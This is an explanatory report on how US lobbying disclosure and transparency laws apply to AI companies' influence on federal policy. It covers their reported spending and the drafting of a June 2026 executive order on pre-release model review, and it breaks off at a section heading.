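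Whether a firm must register can depend on how it divides work among its staff. In an example from the Secretary and the Clerk, a law firm has two lawyers working for one client. One contacts officials but spends only 15% of her time for the client on lobbying, while the other spends 25% of his time on lobbying but contacts nobody. Neither is a lobbyist under the Act, so the firm does not have to register for that client, however much the client pays. A company could divide its Washington work the same way, with policy staff who prepare the case and executives who present it to officials.

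An employer with at least one person who meets the definition must register only if the money involved passes a threshold. Since 1 January 2025, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Notices and Announcements* and the guidance, a company with in-house lobbyists must register if it spends or expects to spend more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. For an outside firm, the threshold is $3,500 in income from a client. Both thresholds rise with inflation every four years, and the next adjustment is due in January 2029. The threshold matters for small advocacy groups, but a frontier developer with a Washington office passes it within days. A company that meets both tests has 45 days to register.

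### The tax-code option

Companies may count their executive-branch lobbying using either the Act's definitions or those in section 162(e) of the tax code, which stops businesses from deducting lobbying costs. The tax code's list of officials is shorter. Outside the White House Office, it covers only the two most senior officers of each other agency in the Executive Office, plus cabinet-level officials and their immediate deputies.

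A company that uses the Act's definitions must treat an email to a science office aide as a lobbying contact, while a company that uses the tax code need not. On an ordinary reading of the tax code, Lutnick counts as a covered official and Kessler does not, although Kessler's part of Commerce runs the export controls. Nvidia, whose business in China depends on those controls, uses the tax-code method, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic use the Act's definitions.

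The tax-code method can also make a company's lobbying look larger, because it includes spending on state lobbying and on campaigns that urge the public to contact officials. The Act leaves out both, but a company using the tax-code method may not subtract them. Nvidia's total may therefore be higher or lower than it would be under OpenAI's method. A company must use the same method for the whole calendar year.

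### Four contacts, four results

If a frontier developer's chief executive talks to Bessent about a draft executive order, the conversation is a lobbying contact, because Bessent is a covered official, the order is a covered subject and no exception applies. But the chief executive is not a lobbyist unless he makes another contact and spends at least a fifth of his working time on lobbying, which is 130 hours a quarter for someone who works 50 hours a week.

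The guidance describes a nearly identical case, in which a defence contractor's chief executive meets a Pentagon official about renewing a contract. The contractor counts his plane ticket, a share of his salary and benefits, and the time of the assistant who prepared his talking points in its quarterly lobbying spending, but does not report his name. Companies list only the agencies that their lobbyists contacted, so the AI developer could also leave the Treasury off its report if none of its lobbyists approached the department. If the developer had no registered lobbyists, neither the meeting nor its cost would appear in the filings.

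The public record is clearest when a registered lobbyist emails a science office aide suggested wording for a policy plan. The company reports the lobbyist's name, the issue and the office contacted, but not the aide's name, the date or the wording. An email that only asks for a meeting or for news of the plan's progress is not a lobbying contact, but the time spent on it counts towards the lobbyist's 20% threshold if it leads up to a lobbying contact.

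An engineer who briefs a career scientist at the testing centre is not making a lobbying contact, because the scientist is not a covered official. This is true even if the engineer persuades the scientist to change how the government tests models for cyber abilities, which may affect the company more than many clauses in a bill. If Raman joined the briefing and the talk turned to policy, the engineer would be making a lobbying contact, because Raman directs NIST, an Executive Schedule post. Even then, the company would not name the engineer unless lobbying took up at least a fifth of the engineer's time. The cost of preparing the briefing counts toward the company's lobbying total if staff intended from the start to use the material with covered officials.

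Answering a public request for comment is not a lobbying contact either, but the public learns more from this case than from the other three because the agency often posts the company's full response. If the company's lobbyist later takes the same document to a covered official and argues for it, that meeting is a contact. The public therefore learns least from the Act when a company relies on its most senior or most technical people.

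### What the companies report spending

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia have all increased their reported lobbying spending many times over since 2024 or earlier. The table gives their totals, in millions of dollars, for lobbying both Congress and the executive branch.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.72 | 3.1 | 1.56 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| OpenAI | 1.76 | Between 1.2 and 3.2 | 1.02 | 1.20 | 1.53 |
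| Nvidia | 0.64 | 6.0 (uncertain) | 2.0 or less | 1.40 | 2.15 |

Anthropic's figures are the most reliable. Its quarterly totals for 2024, which LegiList compiles from the filings, range from $100,000 to $250,000 and add up to $720,000. Quartz (2026) reports that the company spent $3.1 million in 2025, and its 2026 spending passed that amount by the middle of the year. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent nearly three times its 2024 total.

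OpenAI's total for 2024 comes from PowerMap (2026), a little-known site that compiles lobbying data. It deserves some caution because PowerMap puts the company's 2023 spending at $260,000, while PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025), citing the Financial Times, gives $380,000. The quarterly reports allow only a range for 2025. OpenAI spent $560,000 in the first quarter, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), and $620,000 in the second. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026), citing The Verge, reports that OpenAI first spent more than $1 million in a quarter in 2026, so its 2025 total was at most about $3.2 million.

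Reported figures for Nvidia's lobbying spending conflict. Infobae reports $6.04 million for the first nine months of 2026, with spending up 53.5% from the second quarter to the third. Given a third-quarter total of $2.15 million, that implies $1.40 million for the second quarter and $2.49 million for the first. But UA.News reports that Nvidia had never spent more than $2 million in a quarter before the third. The two reports cannot both be right, and Infobae's figure of $6 million for 2025 may contain the same error. By any of these figures, spending has grown substantially from $640,000 in 2024.

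Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic each declared record lobbying spending in the third quarter of 2026. Their combined total was $5.79 million, about 27% more than in the second quarter, and Nvidia accounted for roughly three-fifths of the increase. OpenAI's spending rose by more than a quarter and Anthropic's by about 7%. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had spent more than Nvidia in the second quarter, an order that reversed in the third.

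The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, gives a higher figure for the same quarter. Its *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) put the three companies' combined spending at about $7.5 million, up 22% from the second quarter and nearly 60% from a year earlier, and their total since the start of 2024 at about $37 million. Infobae attributes the gap between $7.5 million and $5.79 million to Nvidia's accounting method. That cannot be the reason, because the method affects the amount Nvidia declares and cannot produce two different totals from the same three declared amounts.

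Double counting is a more likely explanation. Outside lobbying firms file their own reports on what each client pays them, and Anthropic alone hired at least three such firms between November 2025 and January 2026. The Secretary and the Clerk require a company that uses the Act's method to include those payments in its own total. Adding the firms' reported income to the companies' reported spending therefore counts the same money twice. Whether POGO did this is unclear, but the lower sum is safer to use.

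Another error appears in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), which again relays the Financial Times. It reported that in the first half of 2026 OpenAI had nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million "compared to the same period in 2022", while Anthropic had nearly tripled its own to $3.53 million. The comparison year should be 2025. OpenAI spent $1.18 million in the first half of that year and Anthropic $1.27 million, so the increases were 88% and 178%, which match the article's description. OpenAI did not begin lobbying until 2023, according to an earlier PYMNTS article. That article wrongly gives OpenAI's spending for the first half of 2025 as $1.8 million, which may be $1.18 million with a digit missing or the total for 2024.

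Companies that specialize in AI still spend less on lobbying than the largest technology companies. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta spent $5.8 million, Amazon $4.4 million, Google $3.6 million and Microsoft $2 million, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). A year later, Anthropic and Nvidia were spending roughly as much as Microsoft. In early 2026, six leading technology and AI companies employed 307 lobbyists, 174 of them at Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company (Fortune, 2026).

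Estimates for the whole industry are less precise because lobbying reports do not divide a client's payments by issue. Analysts must either count the whole fee whenever a report mentions AI or assume that some part of it went to AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimates that lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the last quarter.

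Even a single company's total is an estimate. The Act requires a good-faith figure, rounded to the nearest $10,000, and sets no special record-keeping rules. One company might ask its staff what share of their time went to lobbying, while another might report the whole budget of its Washington office. The Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House accept either approach.

### What a filing contains

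Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter covers the months in which the administration drafted the June order and placed export controls on Mythos. The company filed it on 20 July, the deadline. The report groups the company's lobbying under seven headings, including the computer industry, defence and energy. For each, it lists the issues, the parts of government contacted and the lobbyists involved.

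The computer industry heading has 25 entries. Some name bills, including the Chip Security Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act, which concerns export controls. Others are as brief as "Matters related to Artificial Intelligence Oversight". Anthropic lists AI legislation, regulations and standards in one entry. Another covers Pentagon procurement, supply-chain risk and the company's acceptable use policy, which sets rules on what customers may do with its models. The company also names seven lobbyists, both houses of Congress, the White House Office, Commerce and the Treasury.

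The two departments were new, as Anthropic had listed only Congress and the White House Office in the first quarter. The change fits the account of how Bessent and the Treasury entered AI policy that spring. It is good evidence that Anthropic's lobbyists contacted the Treasury between April and June, which was otherwise reported only by unnamed sources. But Anthropic does not mention the June order, and the form does not link departments to issues, so the lobbyists may have approached the Treasury about the cybersecurity clearinghouse, the voluntary review, export controls or something else on the list.

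Omissions are as hard to interpret. Anthropic lists Pentagon procurement as an issue but does not list the Pentagon among the places it contacted. Its lobbyists may have taken the matter to Congress and the White House instead, or spoken only to Pentagon officials whom the Act does not cover. Lawyers or executives who are not lobbyists may also have dealt with the department. The science office and NIST are missing too. Filers should choose the most specific agency on the government's list and use the parent department only if the list lacks the unit they contacted, so "Commerce" could still mean the secretary's office or a small unit such as the testing centre.

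Some entries appear to carry over from one report to the next. Anthropic still listed the AI diffusion rule in mid-2026, more than a year after Commerce announced it would rescind the rule. An entry shows that a lobbyist worked on the subject, but not how much.

Newly listed lobbyists must disclose any covered government posts they held in the previous 20 years. These disclosures can show movement between government and industry that the companies' own announcements may not. Of the three lobbyists Anthropic added in early 2026, one had been a special assistant to the president and liaison to the Senate until January 2025, and another had worked at the Defense Department in 2024 before returning to a congressional office.

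According to Infobae and UA.News, OpenAI lobbied in the third quarter on copyright, cybersecurity evaluations of frontier models, frameworks for safety oversight, and antitrust protection for competitors that share information. It contacted Congress, the White House, Commerce, the State Department and the Small Business Administration. Neither outlet lists the Treasury, although it was running the clearinghouse by then. If Altman or another executive dealt with the Treasury directly, OpenAI had no duty to list it. Nvidia reported lobbying on export controls, competition policy, quantum computing, 6G networks and responsible AI design. Companies do sometimes name an executive order, as Anthropic did in its report for the same quarter, which included Trump's order on the term "Super Intelligence".

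### What the reports leave out

A company does not have to name the officials its lobbyists spoke to, give the dates or number of the conversations, or attach the drafts and letters the lobbyists handed over. Its filings also do not separate spending on the executive branch from spending on Congress, so readers cannot tell whether Anthropic's $1.97 million in the second quarter went mainly toward the June order or toward bills.

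The filings also omit the company's position on the issues it lists, and Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) warns readers not to infer support or opposition from an entry. For example, Anthropic and Nvidia both list export controls, but they were on opposite sides over sales of the H20 to China.

This gap weakens a common interpretation of the spending figures. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that all the money was on the side of no regulation and no accountability. POGO adds that companies' stances vary and that some favour more oversight. According to PYMNTS, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the Financial Times that the companies were lobbying for government support of their industry as much as against regulation. The filings don't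 show how the money divides between these aims, and public statements and comments are a better guide.

When a trade association such as NetChoice lobbies, the Act treats the association as the client, not its members. A member that pays more than $5,000 in a quarter towards the lobbying and helps to direct it must normally appear in the association's registration, but a public membership list on the association's website can replace that entry. Companies that use the Act's method also include the lobbying share of their dues in their own totals, but do not have to name the association.

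Companies and lobbyists file a separate report twice a year on political contributions and payments for events honouring officials. Executives who are not lobbyists do not file one, so the Act did not require Altman to report his inauguration gift. Other transparency rules cover some of what the Act leaves out.

The reports are also less useful to anyone who wants to take part in a decision because they come late. Companies have 20 days after the end of a quarter to file. Anthropic's report on its spring lobbying arrived seven weeks after Trump signed the June order. Reports on lobbying since 1 October, including any contacts with Clayton's Super Intelligence Force, are due on 20 January 2027, about two weeks before the Force must deliver its own report.

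### Enforcement and audits

The Secretary and the Clerk review filings for accuracy, completeness and lateness, and they write to filers who seem to have made a mistake. They cannot impose penalties themselves, but if a filer does not respond properly within 60 days, they refer the case to the US Attorney for the District of Columbia. Someone who knowingly fails to correct a defective filing, or knowingly breaks another part of the Act, faces a civil fine of up to $200,000. Someone who does so corruptly can be imprisoned for up to five years. Knowingly making a material false statement in a filing can also be a crime under the general federal law on false statements.

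The two offices interpret the requirement to describe issues more strictly than some filers seem to. They say that a bill number alone is not enough, and that a report must let the public understand the specific issue without outside knowledge. Anthropic's entries on "oversight" and "standards" do this poorly, since a reader cannot tell which oversight scheme or whose standards the lobbyists discussed. But the Act requires "specific issues" without defining how specific they must be.

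The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, checks lobbyists' compliance every year. Its *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* audit examined samples of quarterly reports and contribution reports. These audits can find filers who left out a former government job or cannot support a spending estimate. They are less able to find people who should have registered and did not, because the samples come from reports that lobbyists have filed. They also provide no check on a chief executive's call to a cabinet secretary if the company counted the call's cost and lawfully left out the other details.

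## What other rules reveal about meetings and documents

Other transparency laws can reveal more than lobbying reports do, but which ones apply depends on the legal form of the decision. When an agency writes a binding rule, the public can read the comments and often learn who met the White House reviewers. The government can keep drafts and meetings to itself when the president signs an order or companies agree to a voluntary scheme, and most federal AI policy since 2025 has taken one of these two forms.

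### Rules, orders and agreements

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 normally requires an agency to publish a proposed binding rule, take written comments and answer the significant ones when it issues the final rule. The agency keeps these papers in a public docket. The law does not require agencies to log private meetings about a rule, though many do so under their own policies.

Executive Order 12866, which Bill Clinton signed in 1993, requires agencies to send significant rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office, before publishing them. During this review, only OIRA's administrator or a designee may hear outsiders' arguments in person or by phone, and OIRA must invite the agency to any meeting. OIRA then publishes the date, the subject and the names of the people who took part, including any executives who never appear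 in lobbying reports. Trump extended the review to independent commissions in February 2025, so it now covers significant rules from the FTC and the SEC.

The log covers only conversations with OIRA. If Huang persuaded Lutnick of something before Commerce sent a rule to OIRA for review, the log would not show it.

Export controls bind companies but leave a thinner record than most rules. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts Commerce from the usual duty to take comments, so the department could issue November's interim rule on overseas data centres without proposing it first. An order to a single company is not a rule. *Complaint* (2026), which the pro-democracy nonprofit Protect Democracy filed in a lawsuit discussed below, says that on 12 June Commerce gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with the directive that took Fable and Mythos offline. The department lifted the controls on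 30 June and did not have to open a docket for either step.

Under a 1962 order, the budget office reviews a draft executive order and the attorney general checks its form and legality before the president signs it. Nobody has to publish the drafts or say who suggested the wording. For voluntary agreements, nobody has to publish even the final text. Data Privacy and Security Insider reported that the National Cyber Director's office sent a draft of the review framework under the June order to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which returned joint edits. If the companies had filed those edits as comments on a proposed rule, Meta or a university could have read and answered them. A person familiar with the talks told Fortune (2026) that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. Smaller and open-source developers worried that the framework would entrench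 closed models with government approval.

### When a group of outsiders must meet in public

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972 to give the public more access to the advice that officials get from groups of outsiders. The law covers any committee, panel, task force or similar group that the president or an agency "established or utilized" to obtain advice or recommendations. It does not cover groups made up entirely of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees.

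A group that falls under the law needs a charter stating its authority, objectives and duties, such as the Department of War's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board Charter*. Its membership must be "fairly balanced" in the points of view represented, and the government must guard against improper influence by special interests. Officials must announce meetings in the Federal Register, let the public attend, keep detailed minutes and make the group's papers available. They may close a session to protect classified information or trade secrets, but must give their reasons in writing. For example, a Federal Register (2026) notice closed the first two hours of a two-day June meeting of an advisory committee to NIST.

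The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989). The Justice Department had long asked an American Bar Association committee for confidential opinions on possible judges. Public Citizen, a consumer group, and the Washington Legal Foundation sought access to the committee's meetings and papers. Justice William Brennan, writing for five of the eight justices who took part, concluded that the law did not apply because the Bar Association had formed the committee itself, without federal money. The department had "utilized" the committee, to use the law's word, in the ordinary sense. But Brennan reasoned that Congress could not have meant the word so literally, because the law would then cover a president who consulted his own party before choosing a cabinet. The other three justices thought the text did cover the committee, but that applying it would intrude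 on the president's power to nominate judges.

Lower courts have since held that a group counts as "utilized" only if the government actually manages or controls it. In 2005, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled on Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, which critics said industry lobbyists had effectively joined. The court held that outsiders do not turn a group of officials into an advisory committee unless they have a vote or a veto.

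Clayton's Super Intelligence Force can meet companies in private because its members are all officials. The public has no right to know how much time the Force gives companies and how much it gives the consumer and public interest groups it is also supposed to consult. If Clayton's own intelligence office set up a panel of outsiders, he could exempt it by finding that national security prevented it from complying.

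### The science advisers' report on AI risks

At its first meeting, in October 2026, the Force decided to commission a report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), whose members include Huang, Zuckerberg and Brin. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, relaying a White House account, lists the report's subjects as cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". PCAST fits the definition of an advisory committee because it has outside members and exists to advise the president. The Energy Department accepted this in a 2024 Federal Register notice, *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST)*, which said the law required the department to announce the council's meetings.

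Under Biden, PCAST published minutes of its meetings. *Public Meeting of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2024), for example, names everyone who took part. According to PCAST, its rules let members of the public speak for up to two minutes each, for ten minutes in total, and submit written comments of up to ten pages.

Trump's order re-establishing the council, in the Federal Register (2025), gives the president's duties under the Federal Advisory Committee Act to the energy secretary only "insofar as" the law may apply. Earlier presidents used the same caveat, which preserves the argument that Congress cannot regulate how a president takes advice. The order also lets the council create subcommittees and ad hoc groups that send it preliminary information. Under the regulations, a subcommittee that reports only to its parent committee does not have to meet in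 public. Members could therefore do much of the work on the risk report in private, but the full council would still have to deliberate on it, and could close that meeting only for reasons such as classified content.

The council's membership could be challenged as unbalanced. *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026) reports that almost all of the 13 members named in March 2026 were current or former chief executives of technology companies, and one was a university scientist. During Trump's first term, eight of 15 were university scientists. The White House promised further appointments, which could change the balance. With only the first 13 members, however, people whose companies build, fund or supply AI would assess its risks, with hardly anyone to represent workers, consumers or independent safety researchers. Before Trump named any members, a letter from Representative Valerie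 Foushee and other members of Congress asked for more openness about the council.

Courts have sometimes enforced these duties. In 2020 Judge John Bates ruled that a policing commission made up entirely of law enforcement officials violated the balance requirement. The same year, another federal judge ruled that the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had to open its meetings. Congress had created that commission, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired it. Its members included Safra Catz of Oracle, who is now on PCAST. Judges disagree, however, about whether "fairly balanced" is precise enough for a court to apply, so a challenge to PCAST's balance could fail.

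### Joint meetings with the companies

The accord's signatories have pledged to meet regularly to set best practices for the industry. The Federal Advisory Committee Act does not apply to companies that meet by themselves. If officials join them, whether it applies depends on who runs the group and what it produces. The law is aimed at collective advice, and the regulations exclude meetings where participants only exchange facts or give individual opinions, such as one where six executives each speak for their own company. A standing group that Clayton convened and asked for a joint recommendation on testing standards would come close to the law's definition of an advisory committee.

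The joint edits to the review framework are a harder case because three companies gave the government one answer, which looks like collective advice. Under *Public Citizen*, the law probably still doesn't cover them, since nothing reported so far suggests that the cyber office formed the companies into a committee or managed their work. Officials can therefore often avoid the duty of openness by choosing how to set up a meeting.

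### What a records request can reach

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) gives anyone the right to request federal agency records. An agency normally has 20 working days to respond, and a requester who gets no answer can sue. According to National Law Review's *Are ChatGPT Records Subject to FOIA?*, an agency record is a document that the agency created or obtained and controls at the time of the request. An email a company sent to Bessent would therefore be an agency record, but the company's private note of a call with him would not. In a case against the science office, the appeals court in Washington held that a work email is not outside FOIA merely because it is in an official's private account.

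FOIA covers agencies, including Treasury, Commerce and the science office. In 1971 the same court found that the law covered the science office's predecessor because it evaluated federal programs as well as advising the president. FOIA does not cover the president's immediate staff, or White House units whose only function is to advise and assist him. A request can therefore reach a letter from Altman to the science office, but not the same letter to Stephen Miller. Kratsios both runs the science office and advises the president, so there is room to argue about which role he was in when he received a document. The Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates and advises, is probably not an agency, but the papers its members keep at the FTC or the Treasury are still agency records.

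Exemption 4, one of FOIA's nine exemptions, protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information, which can include test results, details of unreleased models and customer lists. Officials must usually warn a company before releasing material it has marked as confidential, and the company can object or go to court. A company's argument for a lighter rule is not a trade secret, and an agency must release whatever it can reasonably separate from the protected parts.

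Exemption 5 covers internal deliberation, including drafts and advice that officials exchange before a decision, so it should not cover most lobbying. In 2001 the Supreme Court refused to apply it to papers that Native American tribes had sent the Interior Department, because the tribes were pursuing their own interests and not acting as neutral consultants. By that reasoning, the edits from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not internal government documents, and officials would need another ground to withhold them.

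### Thirty withheld records

On 7 August 2026, Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the review framework, the names of the participants, the terms of the Treasury-led clearinghouse (which the White House calls GOLD EAGLE) and the legal authority for the framework and the clearinghouse. A White House official had told reporters that the framework was finished but that officials would not "broadcast" unclassified material "to everyone". According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the June order classifies the tests and threshold for covered models, but not the framework itself.

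The agencies had produced nothing when the group sued on 1 September. Only the cyber office had addressed the substance of the request, saying it would need more than 20 days "due to limited resources", according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026). That month, more than two dozen groups from the left and right urged the White House to publish the framework, Semafor reported.

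On 30 October the cyber office answered for all four agencies. It had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld every page, although the administration had reached an agreement with the group in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny, a small specialist site, gives the best account of the accompanying index, which describes each withheld document, in *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The report links to the original.

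This list includes the seven-page framework, dated 31 July, and a draft executive order dated 24 May. The draft came three days after the White House called off the first signing, so officials were reworking the text almost at once. The other 28 records are messages, dated 25 June to 17 September, giving AI laboratories the names of "trusted partners" that the government had cleared for early access to a model. The officials argue that these names come from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. If so, the laboratories probably had a large part in proposing who would get early access. The messages began more than a month before the framework was final.

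Some of the government's reasons for secrecy are stronger than others. Exemption 4 is meant to protect material such as customer lists. The cyber office also withheld the framework on national security grounds, under a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and as privileged internal advice. Those claims are harder to reconcile with the official's remark that the document was unclassified and with the fact that the government had shared its terms with companies. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of them by 6 November.

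Records requests about other AI companies have produced somewhat more documents. American Oversight, a watchdog group, sued several agencies for officials' emails with Palantir, a data analysis contractor that does not train frontier models. Law & Crime's *Trump admin violating FOIA by refusing to release documents about Palantir* reports that the group had received one partial response, 619 pages from the Internal Revenue Service. As far as public reporting to early December 2026 shows, no request made in 2025 or 2026 has produced the text of a frontier developer's messages to the offices that shape AI policy.

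### Presidential records and visitor logs

The Presidential Records Act of 1978 makes the papers of the president's own staff public property. The public cannot request them under FOIA until five years after the president leaves office, and a president can restrict some categories, including confidential advice, for up to 12 years. According to American Oversight, Trump's first-term records opened to requests on 20 January 2026. On the same timetable, the public could first request Miller's correspondence with AI executives in January 2034.

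That depends on the White House keeping the records. On 1 April 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Presidential Records Act is unconstitutional and that the president need not comply with it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping*. Judge Bates, who had also decided the policing case, ruled against the administration. His 20 May injunction requires most White House staff to comply with the act, according to *DOJ opinion declares Presidential Records Act unconstitutional* (2026) on The Standing, a little-known site.

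The administration appealed, arguing that keeping all the records is a burden and could discourage advisers from speaking frankly (KJZZ, *Do Americans own the president's papers?*, 2026). *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the judges pressed the government's lawyer hard at the 16 October hearing. No ruling had been reported by early December.

Visitor logs would be the simplest evidence of who meets the president's staff. The Biden administration voluntarily released logs of appointments from its first day. The Trump administration will not release its logs, a White House official said in the Washington Examiner's *Trump White House will not release visitor logs* (2025). Judicial Watch's *Trump Won't Disclose White House Visitor Logs* notes that a 2013 appeals court ruling, written by Merrick Garland and sought by the Obama administration, allows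 this. The ruling treats logs of visits to the president and his staff as outside FOIA, but still allows requests for logs of visits to White House offices that are themselves agencies, which should include the science office.

White House visitor logs also miss meetings held elsewhere. The National Security Archive (2021), a research group that sued for the logs from Trump's first term, found that the Secret Service had orders not to keep records of visitors to his own properties, where he often did official business.

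### Open standards under Circular A-119

Different rules would matter if the signatories' best practices became a government standard. Under a 1995 law, agencies must use technical standards from "voluntary consensus" bodies where practical, instead of writing their own. Under the budget office's Circular A-119, last revised in 2016, such a body must let interested parties take part, prevent any single interest from dominating, and give members notice of proposals, time to study drafts and a way to appeal. Consensus means general agreement after a fair attempt to resolve objections.

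A group limited to frontier developers would not meet this definition. But the circular governs agencies, so companies can still write whatever practices they like. It also does not bar an agency from adopting a narrower group's standard or give outsiders a right to sue. A critic could cite it if NIST or the Pentagon adopted the signatories' practices wholesale, but the agency could explain its choice and proceed. Public access to records would also be a problem if a private regulator did the work, because FOIA and the Federal Advisory Committee Act do not cover bodies like FINRA.

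### What each contact leaves behind

| Contact | Record | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Comment on a proposed rule | Public docket | Usually the full text, before the final rule |
| Meeting or call with OIRA about a rule under review | OIRA log | Date, subject and names |
| Chief executive's call to Bessent about a draft order | Any emails, notes or calendar entries at the Treasury | Nothing automatically; documents on request, subject to exemptions |
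| Company's edits to a voluntary framework | Agency emails | Documents on request; none released in the framework case |
| Email to the science office | Agency record | Text on request, apart from protected parts |
| Email to the chief of staff | Presidential record | Nothing until at least 2034 |
| Visit to the president's staff | Visitor log | Nothing until at least 2034 |
| Advice from a PCAST member | Notices, minutes and papers of the full council | Open meetings, except closed sessions and subcommittee work |
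| Officials' meeting with the accord's signatories | None required, unless the group is an advisory committee | Whatever officials or companies choose to publish |
| Model briefing at the testing centre | Agency record | Little, because Exemption 4 protects confidential test results |
| Work on a voluntary consensus standard | The standards body's own drafts and votes | Depends on the body; interested parties can take part |

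## The June 2026 order on reviewing models before release

The June order's main product was the framework that officials refused to release in October. Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, but he called off the ceremony and signed a slightly different text twelve days later. Most accounts of what happened in between rely on unnamed sources, but some of the later claims can be checked against a leaked copy of the May draft.

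### The May draft

Some administration officials at first considered a stricter approach. They publicly compared their plans to the work of the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a new drug before a company can sell it (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The White House floated a mandatory review of advanced models and backed away from it earlier in May, Politico reported (Wendler, Nickel and colleagues, 2026, *Trump’s big AI order could land as soon as Thursday*).

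Officials from several departments spent weeks negotiating the wording and briefed the leading AI companies on it. At least two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, indicated that they favoured a voluntary review, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). On the night of Tuesday 19 May, the White House began giving details of the draft to a wider group of industry officials. The next day it invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing on Thursday afternoon, which left the wider group less than two days to object.

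SiliconANGLE (2026), relaying Politico, names the order's opponents as Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, who had by then left his White House post. Frazier and Rozenshtein write that one official told reporters Sacks called the president "unbeknownst to anybody" and derailed the order. They place the call on Thursday morning, while Politico reports that Sacks spoke to Trump on Wednesday night. Sacks reportedly argued that companies were already cooperating with the government, that a federal review would slow American developers and help China, and that a voluntary scheme could later become compulsory. Trump told reporters that he did not want anything to get in the way of the American lead over China.

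Politico also reported a more mundane reason, that the chief executives of the top AI companies could not come to the ceremony and planned to send more junior people. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* repeats this. Both reasons may have played a part.

The industry was divided over the draft, and the opponents prevailed that week because they had access to the president at the right moment. Lobbying filings are unlikely to show how this happened, because they seldom name chief executives.

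### What changed before Trump signed

Trump signed the order in private on 2 June. In *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, Pompilio (2026) called the text "nearly identical" to the leaked draft, and a comparison of the two supports her description. The lobbying firm BGR found two notable differences (*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). The table lists them with the provisions that politicians later argued about.

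| Provision | Leaked May draft | Signed order |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for forming the clearinghouse | 30 days | 30 days |
| Deadline for designing the review | 60 days | 60 days |
| Government access before release to trusted partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Commerce's part in designing the review | Director of NIST | Secretary of Commerce, through the director of NIST |
| Compulsory licensing of models | Section gives no authority for it | Same wording |

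The day after the signing, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, questioned Bessent at a Senate Finance Committee hearing. Warner called the order a "watered-down" version of a draft he had seen, which he said was "stronger than strictly voluntary". Bessent replied that the only change was to shorten the deadline for creating the clearinghouse from 90 days to 30, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026).

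Bessent's account does not match the leaked draft, which already gave the Treasury 30 days to form the clearinghouse. The cut from 90 days to 30 applied to the time the government had to examine a model. Bessent may have confused the two provisions or had another draft in mind. A shorter review was a concession to developers, whereas a faster clearinghouse would have been a stricter demand on his own department.

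Warner was right that the order had become weaker, but the leaked draft does not support his claim that it had once been more than voluntary. The draft and the final order contain the same sentence ruling out a licensing requirement. Warner may have seen an earlier version, from when the White House was considering a compulsory review.

The length of the review was a practical problem for developers. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, pointed out that companies had recently released six models within three months. With a 90-day review of each, the government could have been reviewing all six at once, and Frazier and Rozenshtein doubted that the testing centre had the staff for that. PPC Land's *Trump's AI cybersecurity order* (2026) also reports a worry that the wait could keep companies from sharing models with allied governments that run their own safety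 tests. Some industry officials had asked for 14 days, so the final figure was a compromise that favoured them.

Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the change a minor win for the technology industry. The government would still define which models the review covers and help choose who gets early access, and companies still had reason to fear that the scheme would become compulsory. He thought Sacks had delayed the order but lost the larger argument. Cooksey is a lobbyist, but the texts support his assessment. The sentence against licensing was already in the draft that Sacks opposed, so the last-minute calls cannot have produced it.

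### What the order asks of developers

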